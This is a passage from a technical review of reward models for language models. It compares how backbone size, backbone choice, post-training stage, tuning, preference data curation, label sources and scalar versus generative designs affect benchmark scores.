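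Under this formula, each doubling of the data brings a smaller gain than the one before. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons, brings about three quarters of the gain of the first, from 600 to 1,200. In Anthropic's log-linear formula, every doubling brings the same gain. The evidence for the square root over the log-linear formula is weak for the smallest model, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ explains 99.2% of the variance and $\log M$ explains 99.0%. For the two larger models, statistical tests favour the square root.

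The theory has no term for the size of the reward model, so size can affect its predictions only through the fitted constants $a$ and $b$. This looks inconsistent with AceMath, where the smallest models gained almost nothing from extra data on hard problems. But only about a tenth of the test prompts here are tagged as mathematics, and an average over everyday requests could hide such a failure. The range of model sizes is also narrow, with the largest model less than seven times the size of the smallest.

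Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy training labels for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the same formula still explained about 95 to 96% of the variance. Noise in training labels slows learning, but it didn't put a ceiling on measured accuracy, as noisy test labels would, because the test still used the 70B model's original scores. In the OpenAI project, low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but removing them from the training data made the reward model less accurate.

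### What else changes with size

The OpenAI team trained its own backbones on the same sources, for 200 to 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The more recent ladders use downloaded model families, whose developers may have trained the small models on a different number of tokens, taught them to imitate a larger model (distillation), or given them different post-training. Aouad and colleagues removed differences in post-training by using base models, but the AceMath ladder starts from Instruct models, whose post-training may differ.

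Models of different sizes aren't fully comparable even when they are pretrained on the same amount of data. Training on 250 billion tokens gives a 1.3B model about 190 tokens per parameter and a 13B model about 19. Developers now train small models on trillions of tokens, so the gain from size that OpenAI measured in 2020 may not apply to current model families.

The best learning rate also depends on model size. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven rates for each model and chose 0.000015 at 1.3B and 0.000005 at 6.7B. Liu and colleagues also used a lower rate for their 72B reward model than for their 7B one. If a team uses the same rate for every size, differences between the models may reflect how well that rate suits each one. Tuning alone changed the score of one of Malik and colleagues' models by almost 14 points, about four times their gain from 8B to 70B. Aouad and colleagues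 used one rate for all three sizes, but their preliminary runs worked over a twentyfold range of rates, so the problem is probably small in their case.

### Knowledge or better learning

Even a well-controlled comparison of model sizes doesn't show what the larger backbone contributes. It may contain more knowledge, or training on the same labels may improve it more. The gains on factuality and hard mathematics fit the first explanation. Liu and colleagues also report that, among models that write solutions, extra pretraining on mathematics clearly helped small models but added only 0.7 points at 72B, which suggests that size can partly replace training in a subject.

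Other results depend little on factual knowledge. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, so that the wrong person did each thing. Their 1.3B reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time and their 6.7B model 97.2%, which cuts errors by more than half. Everything needed to spot the swap is in the post being summarized, so the larger model must have read it more accurately or learned to give such errors more weight.

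Bai and colleagues found evidence that larger models also handle conflicting labels better. They trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, then gave the harmlessness pairs ten times their normal weight in the loss. The error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. The larger model seems to learn better from preferences, though a richer representation of the text could produce the same result.

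Varying only model size can't show how much of the gain comes from better knowledge, reading or learning from labels, because all three can improve as the parameter count rises. To separate them, researchers need base models of about the same size that differ in what they learned before reward training.

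## Experiments that change the backbone and keep the preference data fixed

In a backbone swap, researchers turn several language models of similar size into reward models using the same preference data. Differences in their scores come from the backbones, or from how well each backbone suits that data and training procedure. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 backbones on one dataset. Malik and colleagues compared only five of similar size, but on three data mixtures, so their results also show whether the best backbone depends on the data.

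### Forty backbones on one dataset

The 40 backbones are chat models from ten developers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Ahrabian and colleagues trained each one twice on HelpSteer2, a small dataset in which people rated answers on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. In the regression version, the reward model learned to predict these ratings using a squared-error loss. Because RewardBench requires one score per answer, the researchers combined the predicted ratings into a weighted sum, choosing the weights for each model that ordered the most validation pairs correctly. In the Bradley-Terry version, the model learned from preference labels for the same answers.

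The researchers tuned every backbone equally, trying ten learning rates for each objective. They then sorted the models into three size groups and compared the best model in each with the Llama model, the usual choice on the leaderboard at the time.

| Size group | Objective | Llama backbone | Best backbone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Regression | 67.8 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 |
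| 3B to 6B | Regression | 77.7 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 3.1 |
| 6B and over | Regression | 83.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.9 |
| Under 3B | Bradley-Terry | 55.6 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley-Terry | 56.9 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 13.6 |
| 6B and over | Bradley-Terry | 68.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 7.4 |

The paper describes these as gains of 3% to 14%, but the figures match percentage points. In relative terms, the largest gain would be 26%. It also comes from the least controlled comparison, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. Qwen2.5 1.5B is closer to Llama in size and beats it by 11.0 points with the same objective.

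Backbones of nearly equal size can produce reward models with very different scores. With the regression objective, Microsoft's Phi-3-small (7.4 billion parameters) scores 72.4 and Qwen2.5 7B (7.6 billion) scores 86.5. With the Bradley-Terry objective, they score 74.1 and 76.1, which shrinks the gap from 14.1 points to 2.0.

More broadly, a backbone's performance under one objective is a poor guide to its performance under the other, even when both objectives use the same answers for training. Across the 21 backbones with at least 6 billion parameters, the correlation between the regression score and the Bradley-Terry score is only 0.11, or 0.32 without Phi-3-small. Falcon3 10B has the third-highest regression score of all 40 models, 85.9, but its Bradley-Terry score is 57.7, lower than those of several models a quarter of its size.

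Unstable training probably explains much of the disagreement, though some backbones may suit one objective better. Ahrabian and colleagues saw far more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry, and several of its scores are close to the 50% expected from random scoring. Their Bradley-Terry model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model from Ai2, scored 62.1. On the same benchmark, Malik and colleagues got 78.8 and 85.9 from Bradley-Terry models with that backbone and much more preference data. The low score therefore came mainly from the training recipe, and the regression results are better for comparing backbones. In those results, replacing Llama raised scores by 3 to 5 points among models with at least 3 billion parameters.

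Ahrabian and colleagues also suggest that regression depends less on backbone quality than Bradley-Terry does, but their scores don't clearly support this. Across all 40 models, scores span 34 points with regression and 22 with Bradley-Terry, because both strong and weak backbones often did badly with Bradley-Terry.

The backbones date from September 2023 to December 2024, and developers have since replaced most of them. Which families won is now of historical interest, but there is no obvious reason for current models of equal size to be more alike than these were.

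### Five backbones and three data mixtures

A comparison on one dataset can't show whether the ranking would hold on another. While developing RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the backbone, the preference data (the Tulu mix, the Skywork mix, or the two combined), the learning rate and the number of epochs. The table gives the RewardBench 2 scores for their five backbones with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

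| Backbone | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 70.9 |
| Mean | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 | 67.0 |

The three Tulu backbones are successive checkpoints of one model. Ai2 trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). It then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers.

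The combined data is best for every backbone, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has the highest mean. To see how much each factor contributes, we can divide the variation among the 15 scores into parts. The total is the sum of squared distances from the overall mean, 67.0. The backbone's part uses the distances of the row means, and the data's part uses the distances of the column means:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i,j}(S_{ij}-\bar S)^2}_{177.5}\;=\;\underbrace{3\sum_i(\bar S_{i\cdot}-\bar S)^2}_{61.2}\;+\;\underbrace{5\sum_j(\bar S_{\cdot j}-\bar S)^2}_{95.3}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{21.1}$$

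The factor is 3 for rows because each row has three scores, and 5 for columns because each column has five. For example, the Llama row lies 3.85 points above the overall mean and so contributes 3 × 3.85², or about 44.5, to the backbone's part. Dividing each part by 177.5 gives 34% for the backbone, 54% for the data and 12% for the remainder. The remainder is the variation that an additive model doesn't fit, so it contains both interaction and noise.

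The same calculation gives very different results for the six domains.

| Scores | Backbone | Data | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all domains | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Factuality | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| Focus | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Safety | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Precise instruction following | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Ties | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Mathematics | 67% | 0% | 33% |

In mathematics, the means for the three data mixtures lie within 0.2 points of each other, while Qwen averages 69.2 and the Tulu backbones average 60 to 61. Qwen with Skywork data or with both mixtures scores 71.6, higher than any 70B model from Malik and colleagues, who attribute this to the mathematical ability of Qwen's Instruct models. Neither preference collection seems to make up for a backbone that is weaker at mathematics.

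In the factuality row, the backbone accounts for little of the variation, probably because the five backbones contain similar amounts of knowledge, while the data mixtures affect factuality scores very differently. Skywork data alone gives scores of 60 to 63, and either mixture containing the Tulu data gives 69 to 76. Judging facts takes knowledge, and most of a reward model's knowledge comes from its backbone, so adding a much larger backbone to the grid would very likely increase the backbone's share.

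So the percentages describe this set of backbones and mixtures, not how important backbones and data are in general. Malik and colleagues also trained some models on Tulu data with the labels reversed, and one of them scored 6.1. If the table had included a column of such scores, nearly all the variation would have come from the data.

The five backbones in the grid are also less varied than they may appear, because all except Qwen descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping only the SFT checkpoint of Tulu leaves the backbone's share at 34%, lowers the data's share to 49% and raises the remainder to 17%. The main result still holds, but it is then based on only three backbones.

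### When the better backbone depends on the data

The clearest interaction in the grid is between Llama and Qwen. Llama leads by 69.4 to 63.7 on the Tulu data alone, but Qwen leads by 73.3 to 72.8 on the Tulu and Skywork data combined. Adding the Skywork data raises Qwen's score by 9.6 points and Llama's by 3.4, a difference of 6.2 points. A team that compared these backbones only on the Tulu data would pick Llama and expect it to stay well ahead.

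Qwen's advantage on the combined data is less certain. Malik and colleagues list two Llama runs on that data with the same learning rate and number of passes, and these scored 72.9 and 71.9. Repeating a run can therefore change the score by more than Qwen's half-point lead.

Qwen's lead also depends on one domain, ties, where it scores 62.4 with the Tulu data, 56.0 with the Skywork data, and 87.6 with the two combined. Ties has only 102 questions but counts for a sixth of the average. Without it, Llama's lead still narrows, from 5.5 points on the Tulu data to 1.8 on the combined data, but Qwen doesn't overtake it. On the combined data, Qwen is 9.9 points better at mathematics, and Llama is 9.8 points better on safety and 9.3 on focus. For most purposes, these differences matter more than which backbone has the higher average.

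Repeated runs also give a rough idea of how much of the 12% remainder is noise. Besides the two Llama runs, two runs of Tulu SFT on Tulu data with matching settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. Together, the two pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between repeats. Scores in the grid typically differ from the additive model by 1.6 points, so at least part of the remainder is probably a real interaction. The noise estimate is weak because it rests on only two pairs, and it doesn't include the effect of tuning some backbones more than others.

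The evidence for an interaction is weaker in mathematics. The typical deviation is 3.2 points, but the domain has only 183 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Some of that error cancels when we compare the models, because they are all tested on the same prompts, but the interaction could still look quite different on a new set.

### Backbones from different post-training stages

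The three Tulu checkpoints allow an unusually well-controlled backbone comparison because they share their architecture, size and pretraining. The next table compares them with the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's Instruct version. The RewardBench column gives Ahrabian and colleagues' regression scores, and the RewardBench 2 column gives Malik and colleagues' scores with both data mixtures.

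| Backbone | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, supervised fine-tuning makes the model a better backbone, raising the score by 11.3 points on RewardBench and 3.3 on RewardBench 2. Over 80% of the RewardBench gain comes from safety and the hard chat questions. Safety also improves the most on RewardBench 2, by 7.1 points. Fine-tuning may help less on RewardBench 2 because Malik and colleagues trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, far more than HelpSteer2 contains. That many pairs could teach a pretrained-only model much of what it missed, such as when to refuse.

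Post-training also helps Qwen2.5 7B, with the score rising from 68.2 for the pretrained-only model to 73.3 for the Instruct model. The pretrained-only Qwen matches Tulu SFT, so model family can matter as much as a stage of post-training.

Results for the later stages differ between the two benchmarks. On RewardBench, the score falls by 2.6 points after DPO and by another 1.4 after RL. On RewardBench 2, it rises by half a point after DPO and does not change after RL. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training focused on human preferences may slightly damage a model's other abilities. They found it surprising that reasoning declined most, since the RL stage was meant to improve mathematics.

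Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Malik and colleagues tested the same two models on both versions of RewardBench. The one built on Tulu RL was slightly ahead on RewardBench 2, but on the original RewardBench it scored 83.7 and the one built on Tulu SFT scored 85.9. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because they trained the two models with different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data.

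The two experiments may disagree because their benchmarks test different things. Reasoning accounts for nearly half of the drop from SFT to RL on RewardBench, and 69% of its reasoning questions are about code. RewardBench 2 has no coding domain, but it does cover factuality and mathematics, where the RL checkpoint beats the SFT checkpoint by 3.1 and 3.8 points. On safety, both experiments rank the SFT checkpoint best of the three. RewardBench 2 also favours Llama Instruct, which gets more than half of its lead over Tulu RL from ties.

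The preference data matters too. The RewardBench 2 scores in the table come from models trained on both mixtures, but with either mixture alone, the SFT checkpoint scores highest of the three. It leads the DPO checkpoint by 1.5 points on Tulu data and 0.7 on Skywork data, differences about as large as those between repeated runs.

The results give good reason to avoid a pretrained-only backbone when a post-trained version exists. They don't show that DPO or RL generally makes a backbone worse, because all the evidence on these later stages comes from one model, and whether they help or hurt depends on the data and the test.

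### Backbones that also read images

For reward models that handle images and text, which backbone is better depends even more on the benchmark. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared eight backbones from two families, Qwen-VL and InternVL, on three multimodal benchmarks and two text-only ones. Qwen2.5-VL 7B beat InternVL3 8B by 80.1 to 75.4 on average across the multimodal benchmarks, but InternVL3 8B won by 76.8 to 63.0 on the text-only ones.

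Both gaps shrank when Zhang and colleagues trained the same two backbones on a more varied mixture of seven preference datasets, including four with text only. Qwen's multimodal lead fell from 4.7 points to 2.9, and InternVL's lead on text fell from 13.8 to 6.3. A backbone's weakness can therefore come partly from a lack of variety in the preference data.

In the backbone comparison, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scores 50.2 on RM-Bench, which is what random scoring would get. In the paper's comparison of datasets, a model with the same backbone scores 65.8 after training on a single multimodal collection. Replacing 50.2 with 65.8 would cut InternVL's lead on text to about 6 points, so something other than the backbone, in the training run or the test set-up, probably caused a large part of the original gap.

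### What the same data leaves unequal

#### Tuning

Giving every backbone the same data doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, partly because the best training settings differ between backbones. Malik and colleagues got the following scores on the Tulu data at a learning rate of 0.000003.

| Passes through the data | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 63.4 | 3.4 |
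| 2 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 0.3 |

Qwen appears clearly better for this data after one pass, which is the common practice, but the backbones are practically tied after two.

Researchers can make such a comparison fair in two ways. They can use identical settings for every backbone, which takes less compute but favours the backbones that happen to suit those settings. Or they can give every backbone the same number of tuning runs and compare the best results, as Ahrabian and colleagues did with learning rates. The second approach is better for someone who plans to tune the chosen model anyway, though it still leaves some choices fixed, such as the number of passes over the training data.

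The RewardBench 2 grid does neither. Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning on Tulu SFT, and each cell in the grid shows the best score from a number of runs that differs between cells. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of nine runs will average about 1.0 point above a typical run, and the best of three about 0.6.

This bias works against Llama Instruct, which still has the highest mean. On Tulu data with one pass and the same learning rate, Llama leads Tulu SFT by 9.4 points (69.4 to 60.0). In the grid, where Tulu SFT benefits from extra tuning, the lead is 5.9 points. Equal tuning would probably widen it.

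#### Chat format

Each chat model marks the beginning and end of a turn in a fixed format that varies by developer, so the same preference pair becomes a slightly different text for each backbone. Some models also have both a non-thinking mode and a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer.

Models also differ in how they switch between these modes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a flag in the user's message, while an earlier project it cites put the flag in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. A team building reward models on such backbones has to choose a mode for each, and a poor choice could make a good backbone look weak.

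The chat format may also contribute to the poor results of pretrained-only backbones. They haven't been through chat training, so they have to learn from the reward data what the turn markers mean as well as which responses are preferred. With a small dataset such as HelpSteer2, this could hurt their results considerably.

#### Earlier exposure to the data

A backbone may already have been trained on the preference data. Ai2 used the Tulu preference data to train the DPO checkpoint, so reward training on that data repeats comparisons for the DPO and RL backbones. The repetition doesn't seem to help. On Tulu data alone, both checkpoints score slightly lower than the SFT checkpoint, which came before the DPO training. They may have had less to learn from those pairs, but the differences are too small to tell.

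Exposure is harder to trace when developers don't publish their training data. Nvidia released HelpSteer2 in June 2024 and two of the 40 backbones later that year, so it could have used the dataset to post-train them. If it did, the benefit was small. In Ahrabian and colleagues' regression results, Nvidia's 4B model scores 77.8, almost the same as Llama 3.2 3B, and its 8B model scores 80.0, below Llama 3.1 8B.

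The backbones' pretraining data may also have included test prompts. This risk is greater with RewardBench than with RewardBench 2, which uses mostly unreleased prompts.

#### Who wrote the answers

Language models write the answers in preference data and benchmarks, and some of these models are related to the backbones under test. The Tulu preference data, for example, includes answers written by Tulu SFT. The grid shows no sign that this makes the data easier or more useful for a reward model with that backbone. Llama Instruct leads Tulu SFT by 5.9 points on the Tulu data and by 3.8 on the Skywork data, so the Tulu backbone does comparatively worse on its own family's data.

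Reward models tend to score text from their own backbone slightly higher, which can bias test results. Malik and colleagues used answers from many different models partly for this reason, but three of the eight models that wrote answers for the mathematics domain belong to the Qwen2.5 family. If these three wrote an unusually large share of the correct answers, the bias would raise the mathematics scores of Qwen-based reward models even if they were no better at judging mathematics. Because the bias is slight, it probably explains only a small part of Qwen's lead in that domain.

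For generative reward models, changing the backbone can change the training data itself. *GRAM-R²* (2025) used 100,000 labelled comparisons to train models to write justifications for preference labels, starting from Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each model then wrote its own justifications for the same comparisons, so the labels stayed fixed but the reasoning available for later training came from a different model each time. The two larger backbones gave better results than the two 8B ones, with RM-Bench scores of 74.3 at 14B and 74.8 at 32B. In this set-up, a stronger backbone can help both by reasoning better and by supplying better training text, and swapping backbones measures the two effects together.

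## Experiments that keep the backbone fixed and change the training

To compare two recipes, researchers can train both on copies of the same checkpoint and test the results on the same benchmark. The additive model used above for leaderboards shows why this works. If we add a term $\gamma_{ij}$ for how well recipe $j$ suits backbone $i$, the difference between recipes 1 and 2 on that backbone is

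$$S_{i1}-S_{i2}=(r_1-r_2)+(\gamma_{i1}-\gamma_{i2})+(\varepsilon_{i1}-\varepsilon_{i2}).$$

The backbone's own contribution $b_i$ cancels, so nobody has to measure it. The result still depends on how well each recipe suits this particular backbone and on random variation between training runs.

### Learning from comparisons or from ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models learn better from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss, or from ratings of single answers, using regression. Each public dataset had only one of these kinds of label, so comparing the objectives also meant comparing datasets. For this experiment, annotators separately rated two answers to each prompt and also recorded which was better and by how much, with a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. After the team dropped pairs without a clear preference, 6,766 remained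 for training.

All models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. If $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the three Bradley-Terry losses were

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The regular loss does not use the strength of the preference. The margin loss requires a wider reward gap for pairs with stronger preferences, and the scaled loss gives those pairs more weight.

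| Objective | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model leads the best pure Bradley-Terry model by 0.3 points, or about nine pairs if every pair counted equally. That gap is too small to rank the objectives from one score each. The choice among Bradley-Terry losses makes a larger difference, 1.2 points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the type of objective matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

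The two kinds of label were also nearly redundant, since preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, which may be why training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result in the table. Moving the weights further in the direction of the second round of training raised the score to 94.1, though part of that gain could come from choosing the best of the 28 step sizes tried.

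The two objectives nearly tied at 70B, but the gap between them varied widely across the 40 backbones that Ahrabian and colleagues later studied using the same dataset.

More elaborate losses haven't reliably helped. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared their Gemma 2 27B reward model with variants that other teams built with modified losses. The original averaged 71.2 over seven benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for LDL-Reward and 65.0 for QRM. The researchers limit their conclusion to this series of models, and they used the regular Bradley-Terry loss for Skywork-Reward-V2.

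Researchers can run the same kind of test on generative reward models. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes two versions of one training pipeline that differ only in the reward used during reinforcement learning. One rewards correct verdicts, while the other multiplies that reward by a score for the quality of the reasons. Training on verdicts alone didn't teach the model to judge reliably whether code was correct. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

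### Better data or more data

Changing the preference dataset can affect a reward model's scores much more than switching between well-tuned objectives. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the same procedure to train a reward model on each of 39 public collections. The models' average scores over seven benchmarks ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. A model trained on all the collections together scored 68.9, half a point below the model trained on the best single collection.

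The best dataset also depends on the test. A collection of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged only 61.7 but had the highest score of any collection, 69.4, on the part of PPE made up of Chatbot Arena votes.

Skywork-Reward-V2 started with 40 million public pairs and curated them in two stages. The first covered about a million pairs. People checked some of them under a written protocol, and a group of language models labelled others. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled ones, and searched the pool for pairs that resembled the ones it got wrong. The language models then labelled those pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

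The second stage was fully automated. It screened the remaining pairs with the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels. A pair passed if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the other reward model or the language-model judges. Curation left 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators had together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, less than half a percent of the size of the final set.

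To find out whether curation mattered, the team trained models on an early version of the mixture with 16 million pairs, treating the data in three ways:

- With the original labels, adding 12 million pairs did not lift the model above the one trained on the seed data.
- With filtered data, scores rose steadily as the set grew, and most of the gain came in the second stage.
- With corrected data, which added back discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scores rose further at every step.

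The filtered set is smaller than the uncurated one, so its advantage can't come from having more data. The gain from reversing labels suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

In the best-known result from these experiments, an 8B model trained on just 1.8% of the mixture, about 290,000 pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged about 73.5 over six benchmarks. Like the 1.7B model's wins over a 70B model, this isn't a fixed-backbone comparison. Also, 290,000 labels might not be enough to repeat the project, because the models that selected and corrected those pairs had learned from other labels.

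In smaller experiments on the first cycle, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues say could be training noise, while human curation added 2.3 points. They then varied the help annotators received.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seed data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs that people judged unaided | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
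| Plus pairs judged under the full protocol | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on these subsets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement is therefore within the range of chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is well outside it.

### Labels from stronger models

The full protocol let annotators use search engines and frontier language models, including OpenAI's o-series, Gemini and Claude. Language models had also written the notes on what to look for. So although the reward model's backbone stayed the same, the labels could reflect the abilities of other, often stronger, models.

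Labels alone can transfer very little information, at most 3.25 megabytes for 26 million pairs. But a model can learn from them which of the features it already detects in an answer should count, and a better labeller makes fewer mistakes about which ones should.

The Skywork results are mixed on how much the labeller's strength matters. Labelling by language models without human guidance added almost nothing, so a strong labeller isn't enough. The final 8B model averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks, while two of its labellers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average 70.4 and 70.8, so it can't simply be imitating them. But the last round of labelling used stronger systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, and the team did not run a version without them.

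Written explanations can pass on far more than labels. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model for image editing that also learned to write critiques. They combined a ranking loss with a language-modelling loss on text written by GPT-5. The team changed the text while keeping the same backbone, Qwen3-VL 8B, and the same 200,000 training samples.

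| GPT-5 text used in training | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (ranking loss only) | 79.2 |
| Neutral descriptions of the images and the edit | 82.3 |
| Critiques shuffled between samples | 68.3 |
| Critiques written without seeing the assigned score | 84.0 |
| Critiques written to explain the assigned score | 85.1 |

Shuffled critiques gave worse results than no text, so the benefit comes from the content of each image's critique. Neutral descriptions, which don't judge the edit, produced 3.1 points of the full 5.9-point gain. The backbone seems to have learned from GPT-5 which features of the images matter. But the finished model outperformed GPT-5, which scored 75.5 as a judge, so the original preference labels must also have contributed a great deal. The experiment can't show how much GPT-5's strength mattered, because no version used text from a weaker model.

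*RationalRewards* (2026) controls for the teacher's influence. It compares its own method, which ties explanations to known preferences, with a model that has the same 8B backbone and the same amount of data but learned directly from the output of Qwen3-VL 32B. If a new method beats such a control, access to a strong teacher can't fully explain the improvement.

A teacher can also affect which examples remain in the training data. When Chen and colleagues collected demonstrations from a 397-billion-parameter model, they discarded those whose verdict contradicted the dataset's label. This removes errors, but also the comparisons that the teacher got wrong, which may include some of the hardest.

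A reward model trained on another model's labels can pick up that model's preferences as well as its ability. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork's first Gemma 2 27B model on the hard chat questions in RewardBench. Their model scored within 2.2 points of Skywork's on the subsets with human labels, but 10.8 to 19.2 points lower on those with GPT-4 labels. They suggest this is because Skywork's training data included pairs judged by GPT-4. The backbones differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but a difference in general ability should have shown up in the human-labelled subsets too.

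A description of a training recipe should name the model that supplies labels or explanations. If a team using a GPT-5 teacher beats a team using human labels on the same backbone, the training method may account for little of the difference.

### A number or a written judgement

Scalar and generative reward models often come from different teams, with different backbones and data. Matched comparisons of the two have given conflicting results.

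In the 70B experiment, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained generative models on the annotators' written reasons for their preferences. The model that wrote a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and one trained to output only the verdict scored 90.0, compared with 92.7 for scaled Bradley-Terry. The models were trained on only about 6,600 tasks, and the authors caution that a larger or more structured set of explanations could change the result.

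Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found the opposite with a much smaller backbone. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the same preference dataset, which also included human-written reasons. The generative model was clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used the models' scores to train a policy. They call the experiment preliminary.

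Part of the conflict may come from how much the test data differ from the training data. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) reports that a scalar model fitted the training distribution markedly better than a generative one, but tended to overfit and generalised less well to RM-Bench and PPE. In the paper's own method, one model writes reasoning and a scalar model reads it before scoring. This method beat both simpler designs on the harder PPE domains, scoring 92.7% on mathematics and 70.0% on GPQA.

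This can't be the full explanation, because RewardBench also differs from the data used in the 70B experiment. How the models learned to reason probably matters too, since copying a few thousand human explanations is quite different from reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

A scalar reward model can also do worse because its training makes less use of the backbone. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a 32B backbone scored 59.9 on an image-and-text benchmark when a small scoring layer read its internal states, and 64.6 when the same backbone acted as a generative judge. This compares two ways of getting a judgement from the backbone, but it doesn't show what full reward training would have achieved with either.

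Accuracy also has to be weighed against computation. Scoring an answer with a scalar model takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written comparison can take hundreds of tokens. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements, or 8,400 generated tokens at 300 tokens each, while a scalar model needs only eight scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by ranking answers against a few fixed reference answers, but they also repeat comparisons and take a majority vote, which adds computation.

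Some designs use written reasoning only where it is needed. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scoring with written reasoning and reports average token savings of 19.2% and 22.5% for two versions. The savings reach 31% and 39% on RewardBench but only about 6% on JudgeBench, where the comparisons are harder. Yang, Long and colleagues' model learns from critiques but doesn't write any when it scores an answer, so it avoids the extra tokens.

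Comparisons on one backbone favour generative models in one respect, because they allow these models far more computation per judgement than scalar models. A scalar model with a larger backbone could use the same amount of computation, and a comparison that held computation equal might have a different winner.

### Retrained and copied baselines

Many papers compare a new model's scores with scores copied from earlier publications, often for models with older backbones. In the main results of Yang, Long and colleagues, their model, built on Qwen3-VL 8B, scores 85.1, and EditReward, built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scores 79.2. They retrained their model on the older backbone to check whether the newer one was responsible for the lead.

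| Model on Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Source of the score | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Reward Modeling | Retrained for the comparison | 83.7 |
| EditReward | Copied from earlier work | 79.2 |
| EditScore, average of four judgements | Copied from earlier work | 72.2 |

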